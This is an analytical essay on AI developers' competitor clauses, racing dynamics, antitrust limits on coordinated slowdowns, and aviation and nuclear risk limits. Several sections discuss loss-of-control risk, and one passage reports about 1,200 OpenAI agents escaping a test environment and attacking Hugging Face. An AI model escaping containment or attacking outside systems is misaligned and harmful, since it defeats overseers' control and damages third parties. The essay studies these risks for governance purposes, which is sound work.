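OpenAI's promise of openness could also help attackers. To show that its safeguards are stricter than a rival's, the company might have to name the rival, which would reveal to attackers which model is less protected. If the announcement raised the number of informed attackers from 30 to 60, expected successes would rise from 0.37 to 0.64 before OpenAI had changed anything. The company could reduce this danger by giving the details only to a regulator or an auditor, though the public would then have to trust their judgment.

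### When one model does not replace another

The inference is much weaker for accidents than for misuse, because the people harmed were not looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give as examples bad medical advice, help with suicide, and the delusions that some users develop after long conversations with chatbots.

Suppose a rival's model has no safeguards and harms one in every million of its 10 million users. A larger company has 100 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate to one in 10 million. Each model harms 10 people, for a total of 20. If the larger company drops its safeguards to match its rival, its model will harm 100 people and the total will rise to 110. Safety frameworks mostly do not cover harms of this kind, so a competitor clause would seldom apply to them. But a company that became used to justifying weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival could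 apply the same reasoning to these harms.

Loss of control, which several frameworks do cover, also works this way. Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second developer's strong safeguards keep its own model's chance to 0.1%. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is about 1.1%. Lowering those safeguards to the rival's level raises it to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. This adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk from the developer's own model and 0.89 to the total, so the total rises by almost as much as it would if the rival's model posed no risk.

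Even this calculation assumes that the models do not affect each other. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, making them harder to control. OpenAI's clause still covers self-improving AI, even though the company lists loss of human control among the dangers of such AI. A rival's weaker safeguards are a particularly poor reason for a developer to lower its own in this area.

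### Whether a rival's conduct is an excuse

The moral objection does not depend on these calculations. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man he knows is planning a murder is responsible for helping him, even if another shop would have sold it and the victim would have died anyway. By the same reasoning, a developer is responsible for the help its model gives, whether or not another developer's model would have given it.

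Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find a closer parallel in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem relatively low, while work on a new pathogen would be harder to justify. But those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight, so they do not make this judgment alone.

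A court might also reject a rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse. A company that introduced a safeguard has shown that it recognised the risk, so it would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. If it removed the safeguard because of a competitor, and announced the change as OpenAI promises to do, there would also be a public record of the decision.

The company might argue instead that the victim would have suffered the same harm without its model, but some courts would reject that defence when several parties contributed to the harm, as in the asbestos example. Williams and colleagues think this could matter when people use more than one model to make fake intimate images of the same person. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would vary by country.

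Developers answer the moral objection by pointing to consequences. OpenAI argues that its safeguards reduce the danger less when a rival's model lacks them, and it promises to stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk, and that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. On this view, keeping a burdensome safeguard that doesn't change the total risk eases the company's conscience but makes no one safer.

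A rival's weaker safeguards are a better reason for relaxing some safeguards than others. A company that pauses for a long time, or adopts security that can withstand a powerful state, could lose its place at the frontier, so a rival's conduct affects whether the sacrifice would achieve anything. A filter that refuses to help with biological weapons is far less of a burden and leaves the company free to continue its research. Anthropic's policy treats the two differently and commits the company to keeping such filters whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction, and would allow the company to weaken an easy safeguard for the same reason as a burdensome one.

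## Why developers find it hard to hold a common line

A developer that lowers its safeguards because of a rival is acting on a guess about what the rival will do, and the rival is guessing about the developer too. Both could prefer that everyone be careful and still end up careless. Whether that happens depends largely on what each would gain by being careless alone.

### Two developers, two choices

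Suppose developers A and B each choose between strict and lax safeguards without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented and combine everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its own exposure to a disaster. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is lax | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best when both are strict. If only one is strict, it gets nothing, because it loses customers and the rival's model is still dangerous. The lax rival wins those customers but gets only 3, because an accident would hurt it too.

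If A thinks B will be strict with probability p, being strict is worth 4p to A. Being lax is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being strict is therefore the better choice only if p is more than two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A believable promise is enough to solve it, because a developer that trusts its rival to be strict has no reason to be lax.

Trust is harder to build among many developers. A developer may benefit from being strict only if all its rivals are strict too. If it has four rivals and each is 90% likely to be strict, the chance that all four will be is about 66%.

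If the payoff for being lax against a strict rival rises from 3 to 5, each developer is better off being lax whatever its rival does. Against a strict rival, it gets 5 by being lax and 4 by being strict. Against a lax rival, it gets 2 by being lax and 0 by being strict. Both developers therefore choose to be lax and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises to match each other's safeguards do not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

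Enforcement can solve the dilemma by changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for being lax turns it into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 makes strictness the better choice whatever the rival does.

Developers can also punish each other, since they release models repeatedly. Suppose each stays strict until it catches the other cheating and is lax from then on, and there is an 80% chance after each release that the contest continues. Cheating then benefits a developer only if its rival takes at least five releases to notice. How well developers can observe each other therefore matters even without a regulator.

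### Which game developers are playing

How hard it is for developers to hold a common line probably depends on the safeguard. Anthropic's experience with its first policy suggests that developers can match each other on measures that place little burden on them. Rivals soon published their own frameworks, and Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing the February 2026 version of its policy that some had also built comparable filters against biological weapons.

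A long pause is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because customers and investors can move to developers that keep going. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, thinks that even the prisoner's dilemma is too hopeful a model. Both players in that game prefer mutual restraint to mutual carelessness. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If one company, B, thinks the danger is small, mutual restraint might give it a payoff of only 1, less than the 2 it gets from mutual carelessness. B would then have no reason to want an agreement.

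Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), modelled a race in which precautions slow a team down and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead in ability, and its rival cares only about winning. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.3, the rival can overtake it by cutting precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team valued a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

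In the model, one winner takes everything, whereas several AI developers now sell similar products. But the model still helps explain why Anthropic promises more caution when it has a clear lead.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot from joint caution, lose little by being cautious alone, gain little by exploiting a cautious rival, and stand to lose a lot if nobody is cautious. Each of these conditions corresponds to a number in the example. If careful customers raised a lone strict developer's payoff from 0 to 1 in the assurance game, that developer would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would also be strict.

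### Anthropic's argument for not stopping alone

Anthropic gave three reasons for giving up its promise to pause. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer show that the risk from a model was low but could not convince others that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. On this point Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable attackers currently impossible and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

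Rivals could not solve all of these problems by cooperating. If every developer slowed down, Anthropic would have more time to improve its security, but it would still need the government's help.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself, defends the change more strongly. He thinks Anthropic would have had to pause, perhaps for years, while others carried on, to meet its old security goals in time. He also confirms that the company felt pressure not to declare a threshold crossed, though he doesn't think this led to unreasonable decisions. He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. The old policy worked well when it pushed many departments to cooperate on filters against biological weapons, but it created little urgency about safeguards that seemed out of reach.

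The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has an interest in the matter. His argument about incentives is still plausible, and it counts against Anthropic as much as for it. If a promise to pause distorted the company's judgment of its own models, outsiders have good reason to want someone else to make that judgment.

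Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible warning, which is one reply to Anthropic. Karnofsky answers that as long as the evidence is ambiguous, a lone pause would look like a false alarm and would help rivals raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone stop.

His answer became weaker in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the incident as a wake-up call for the industry. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards and was still releasing leading models in November. A developer can therefore pause briefly after a visible failure without looking foolish or losing its position, although we can infer little from this about a pause lasting years.

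Critics also object that if Anthropic may continue because others will, every other developer may continue for the same reason. Announcing this reasoning can also lead others to relax their safeguards. Suppose developer A thinks developer B is 70% likely to be strict, and B then announces that it won't be strict alone. If A's estimate falls to 60%, and that is too low for A to stay strict, A will switch to lax safeguards, as B expected.

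Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would have paused for long because of a voluntary policy, so he thinks Anthropic gave up little by admitting it. Some critics reply that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding. They argue that a promise a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep was never a commitment. Karnofsky points out that the idea always included escape clauses. Even so, a company that has revised one promise this way will find it harder to persuade rivals to rely on its next one.

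The reply that Anthropic can most easily accept is that its argument implies it should press harder for regulation. If only joint action will work, a developer that continues alone should do a great deal to bring it about. In February, critics complained that Anthropic treated political will as beyond its control, although developers help create it through what they tell the public.

Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September he wrote that regulation covering all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow the pace. These requests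 answer part of the criticism, but Anthropic risks little by making them while the government seems unlikely to grant them. Its response to a specific proposed rule that would delay one of its own models would be a better test of its support for regulation.

### What rivals can check

A developer can learn little about a rival's safeguards from its public models, and it cannot see the models that the rival is still training or uses only internally. Karnofsky gives this as a reason for keeping Anthropic's conditional promises modest. If Anthropic promised to pause unless rivals could prove they were safe, it might have to take an expensive step that nobody thought useful.

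OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that direct competitors can test each other's models. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and they published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some factual tests, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better.

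The exercise found weaknesses without either company handing over its weights. But the models were already on sale, both companies had volunteered, and neither inspected the other's security or unreleased systems. The exercise would not have revealed a developer cheating on its internal safeguards.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to fill this gap. As Holland & Knight describe the plan, outside organisations such as METR would get ongoing access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much as an employee does. An evaluator could then confirm that a safeguard works without telling competitors how it works.

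Evaluators that everyone trusts may be hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and may donate to the kinds of non-profits that could do the reviewing. Commercial firms have a different conflict of interest, since they may hesitate to criticise a large client. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

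In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams care only about winning, and their abilities and safety levels both range from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both teams know both abilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

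A team that discovers it has only a narrow lead cuts its precautions. In the assurance game, by contrast, evidence that a rival has kept its safeguards gives a developer more reason to be strict. Developers would therefore do better to show each other their safeguards than to report how far their next models have progressed. But OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to know about both its rivals' safeguards and their progress.

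### Changes that developers do not announce

Companies often change their published safety frameworks, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that their own explanations leave out much of what has changed. Rivals can therefore miss changes even in a published framework, which should be the easiest thing for them to check.

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each was unchanged, stronger, weaker, dropped, moved to another document, or new. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. He also asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

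For eight of the pairs, the company had published such an account. These pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment, or its type, and the direction of the change | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

On Zhu's strict measure, which includes both of the last two rows, 64% of changes were silent. He left out xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of them.

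Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research used to give a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. The company dropped the number in a revision that it described as having "sharpened" its capability levels.

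The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. The share of silent changes also depends on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure fell from 64% to 49%.

A more serious weakness of his coding is that no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and language models carried out all the reliability checks. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether a company had fully or only partly announced the change. Even by the lenient figure, which avoids most of that disagreement, companies failed to mention 30% of the changes.

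Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for its largest revision, which it made in February 2026. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, 27 of which Anthropic did not identify at all in its account. He proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. California already requires a justification for material changes and the EU's code requires a changelog, but a company can satisfy either with a general description. A complete list would take a developer very little effort, and it would let rivals notice a weakened promise much sooner.

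### When agreement may be unlawful

Developers that overcame their distrust could still get into legal trouble for agreeing. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint commitment to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Agreeing on safeguards is less obviously a restraint, but it could become one if the companies chose requirements that smaller rivals could not afford, or exchanged their release plans while negotiating.

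Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition was itself unreasonable. Congress has since given some protection to joint research and to organisations that write standards, but Holland & Knight consider it only partial.

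Amodei recognised the problem when he called for a slower pace on 12 September. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption than the waiver Amodei requested, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

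Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when the heads of the other three developers publicly supported Amodei's proposals, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

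The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The complaint includes Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

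The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements may not be enough to prove it. Several executives who praised the same essay might only have shared an opinion. The plaintiffs also have to show harm, which is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November. The plaintiffs could argue that better models would have arrived sooner without the agreement, but that is difficult to prove.

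*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge refused to let it separate. That decision does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

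HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that non-profits asked a California state court in November to halt work on new models until safety measures catch up. A court order to stop would not depend on competitors reaching an agreement.

### How much cooperation the law already allows

Many competition experts think developers exaggerate the legal danger. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of four current and former officials, all sceptical that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on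 safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller is more sympathetic to the companies but also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

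In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. AI developers could share methods for bypassing safeguards, or descriptions of dangerous behaviour, in much the same way. They could also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. But neither route would stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates.

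The sceptics are therefore more convincing about shared tests and technical warnings, which developers can exchange while still deciding for themselves what to release, than about a joint promise to hold back every model above a certain level of risk. The legal question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough for companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Companies face less legal risk if they ask the government to set a risk limit, as even the plaintiffs suing them accept.

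## Aviation: a common numerical limit

Aviation regulators set a risk limit for airliners decades ago. A system failure that could kill several people must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is the same for every manufacturer, whatever its rivals' safety records.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

Regulators based the limit on past accident rates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the reasoning in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of its rules and guidance for large aircraft. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators thought it reasonable to expect new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours.

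But nobody could tell whether an aircraft met that target without adding up the risks from all its systems. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the same steps. Britain's aviation authority developed the target in the 1960s for the supersonic airliner Concorde. At first it limited only the combined risk, but analysing every hazard to check the total proved onerous and somewhat impractical. It then divided the total by 100 to set a limit for each hazard, and the FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

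None of these inputs was precise. The one-tenth share was a rough estimate, and EASA admits that regulators chose the number 100 "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. A limit on each condition therefore controls total risk only if the number of conditions stays near 100. Similarly, a limit on each AI release controls total risk only if there are few releases.

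If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 4,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly 100 million hours altogether. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 10% chance of occurring in that fleet, and 100 such conditions would cause about ten accidents. The FAA stresses that its values are a tool for judging designs, not goals for the accident rate. Most designs also have to satisfy other rules.

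The limit has stayed the same since Concorde, although flying has become safer. By 2019, there was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). If flights average two hours, that is one crash per 5 to 6 million hours. Recalculating the limit with this rate would make it five or six times stricter, though fatal crashes and serious accidents are not quite the same. By keeping the baseline fixed, regulators turned it into an absolute limit. The FAA has kept that limit because safety in service remains acceptable.

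### Severity classes

Engineers first list the ways the aircraft's functions could fail, then classify each one by its effects. The class determines how likely the failure is allowed to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted likelihood per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some physical discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
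| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA does not ask manufacturers to prove that they meet the limit for minor failures. For catastrophic failures, it may accept an estimate up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are imprecise. It also defines several deaths as two or more, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 400.

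Another rule, that no single failure may be catastrophic, applies regardless of the numbers. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. They may leave out a failure only in the rare cases where any experienced person would agree that it won't happen. The rule protects against errors in reliability estimates.

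### Fault trees

Engineers often draw a fault tree to show that a combination of failures is unlikely enough. They start with the event they want to prevent and work down to the component failures that could cause it, then combine the probabilities of those failures.

For example, suppose that an aircraft would crash if it lost all power to its flight controls, and that each power supply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a one-hour flight. With two independent supplies, the chance of losing both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the limit. Adding a third supply reduces the chance to 1 in a trillion, well below the limit.

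This calculation works only if the failures are independent. If all three supplies use the same fluid, and contamination has a 1 in 100 million chance per hour of disabling them together, the risk is again ten times the limit. The design would also break the rule against single failures, because the FAA counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

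Calculated probabilities supplement engineers' judgment rather than replace it. If experience indicates that a failure can occur, the FAA will not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient proof, even if the calculation is correct.

### Why software has no failure rate

Metal parts wear out, and engineers can observe how often similar parts have failed. Software fails because of mistakes in it, not wear. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes and will go wrong whenever the conditions that trigger them arise, so installing three identical computers gives no protection against them.

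The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure occurs when a component stops working as intended, while an error can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA applies its probability values only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". Errors in complex systems need a different approach, because testers cannot try every state the system might enter.

Testing could not establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. To be 95% confident that a program fails less often than that, testers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one computer.

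Manufacturers instead use a process called development assurance. They write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of an error could be, the more rigorous this work has to be. The main software standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Meeting level A is evidence of careful work, but it doesn't measure how likely the software is to fail.

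### Who writes the rules

Aviation divides the task of setting standards among several bodies.

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards that its member states put into their own laws.
- National and regional regulators, such as the FAA and EASA, write the detailed legal requirements and approve each aircraft design.
- Industry bodies publish the engineering methods. SAE International covers the development and safety assessment of aircraft systems, while RTCA publishes DO-178 and a similar standard for electronic hardware. EUROCAE publishes European equivalents.

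The law requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which guidance interprets as a chance of one in a billion. A manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies, but the FAA decides whether to accept it. Industry experts therefore have a large influence on the methods, but individual companies do not set their own level of acceptable risk.

These rules do not let a manufacturer defend its aircraft by arguing that a competitor's is more dangerous. A manufacturer can sometimes support its case by comparing a system with an existing one, but for complex systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA requires close similarity in design and use, and proof that the older design itself complies. The FAA notes that this typically requires access to all the design data for the older system, which a manufacturer is unlikely to have for a competitor's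 aircraft. The competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks do not require proof that the competitor's product is safe.

### How a new aircraft can keep old rules

Aviation still has a baseline problem when a manufacturer modifies one of its own designs. Under the changed-product rule, the parts it changes, and any others the change affects, must normally meet current requirements. Unaffected parts need only meet the older requirements under which regulators approved them. The manufacturer may also use older requirements for changes that are not significant, or where meeting the latest ones would be impractical or add little to safety.

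Without these exceptions, manufacturers might keep an old engine rather than fit a better one and have to prove the safety of the entire aircraft again. But small changes can add up. According to *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA introduced the rule in 2000 because successive changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product". This accumulation resembles risk creep in AI, although a changed aircraft is not necessarily more dangerous than the original.

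Suppose a manufacturer produces three new versions of an aircraft in succession and replaces a randomly chosen fifth of the design each time. Each version would share 80% of its design with the one before, but the third would keep only about half of the original. A regulator that compared each version only with its predecessor could easily miss how much the design had changed since the original.

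### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators approved the original Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 the FAA approved the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, by amending the existing certificate. Some of the requirements that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, some from 2012, when Boeing applied for approval, and others from the years between. Boeing also chose to meet a few requirements introduced after 2012.

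The MAX had new engines and a flight-control function called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS activated on two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. Their panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The rule worked for separate changes, but it did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interacted, or how people would respond. The FAA had also not fully applied some newer requirements and methods that could have helped.

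Boeing had also based the design of MCAS on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft, without checking thoroughly enough that they still applied. It first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later adapted it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. The safety documents did not consistently reflect these changes.

Boeing assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in the accidents did not respond that way. Such assumptions can affect the severity class, because a malfunction that pilots quickly correct is less serious than one they cannot handle. An optimistic assumption could therefore move a deadly malfunction into a milder class, with a looser limit and no rule against single failures. In its own review, the FAA (2021) identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the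 air, as a safety issue. It also found that MCAS could repeat its commands.

### When the manufacturer checks its own work

The FAA had let Boeing employees do a large share of the approvals on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate work this way because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The panel did not object to delegation, provided that the regulator supervises it properly.

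A numerical limit is useful only to the extent that the regulator can check the analysis behind it, and in this case the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The FAA office that supervised Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical features of the MAX. The panel also heard of signs that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work had come under undue pressure. Boeing had also removed information about MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA staff who assessed pilot training were not fully aware of the system.

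### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from two sensors and does not repeatedly push the nose down. In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. In 2024 guidance in line with the same law, the FAA asks manufacturers to document technical details, possible failures and pilots' response times more clearly.

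Reform of the changed-product rule has taken longer. In April 2024 the FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to examine it. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposed 28 changes in July, more than seven years after the grounding. The committee wants the FAA to compare a heavily modified aircraft with a defined "reference type design" when deciding whether it needs a new certificate. For smaller changes, it wants clearer wording so that the FAA takes account of all relevant earlier changes to the design. Both proposals concern the choice of baseline, and the FAA would still have to adopt them.

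### What AI lacks

Aviation regulators could start from a record of accidents over many millions of flight hours, while AI developers have no such record for the worst harms their frameworks cover. The numbers behind aviation's limit were rough too, but engineers could at least estimate how often a pump or sensor fails and compare that rate with the limit.

An airliner also has a defined use. Its manual specifies the conditions in which it may fly, and its safety analysis assumes that crews and mechanics follow approved procedures. People use a general-purpose AI model for tasks as different as homework and finding flaws in software, and its developer cannot list in advance every situation in which it will be used.

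The aviation limit does not cover sabotage, which the industry addresses through separate security standards. It does not put a probability on pilots' mistakes either, because the FAA considers this infeasible. Much of what AI safety frameworks cover is deliberate misuse, so copying aviation's method exactly would still leave out many of the harms that concern AI developers most.

Aircraft designs change slowly enough for regulators to learn from them. The FAA took nearly five years to approve the 737 MAX after Boeing applied, and it did not turn a working group's 2010 recommendations into guidance until 2024. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a model's successor might already be in use before anyone has measured the first model's failure rate.

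Treating AI as ordinary aviation software would not solve the problem, because development assurance depends on engineers specifying what a system should do and checking that the design does it. AI developers train models on data and cannot write a complete list of requirements for how the models should behave, let alone trace each behaviour to a part of the design.

Regulators can control a risk without estimating its probability. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability limits because too many events can lead to an evacuation to calculate the odds of one. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. For harms whose likelihood nobody can estimate, AI regulators could likewise require every developer to adopt specific safeguards and show that they work.

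## Nuclear power: a total limit and a limit on each change

Nuclear regulators, like aviation regulators, based their limits on risks that people already faced. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, adopted safety goals under which a plant should add almost nothing to its neighbours' risk of dying. Its later guidance on changes to existing plants covers both the risk each change adds and the plant's total risk.

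### One tenth of one percent

The safety goals include two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains that the commissioners wanted a figure low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it.

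If 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the plant may add a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for death from cancer.

Under the goals, the risk to society from nuclear power should also be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity in other viable ways, and should not add significantly to other risks. A nuclear plant that is safer than a coal plant would therefore still fail to meet the goals if it posed a large risk to its neighbours.

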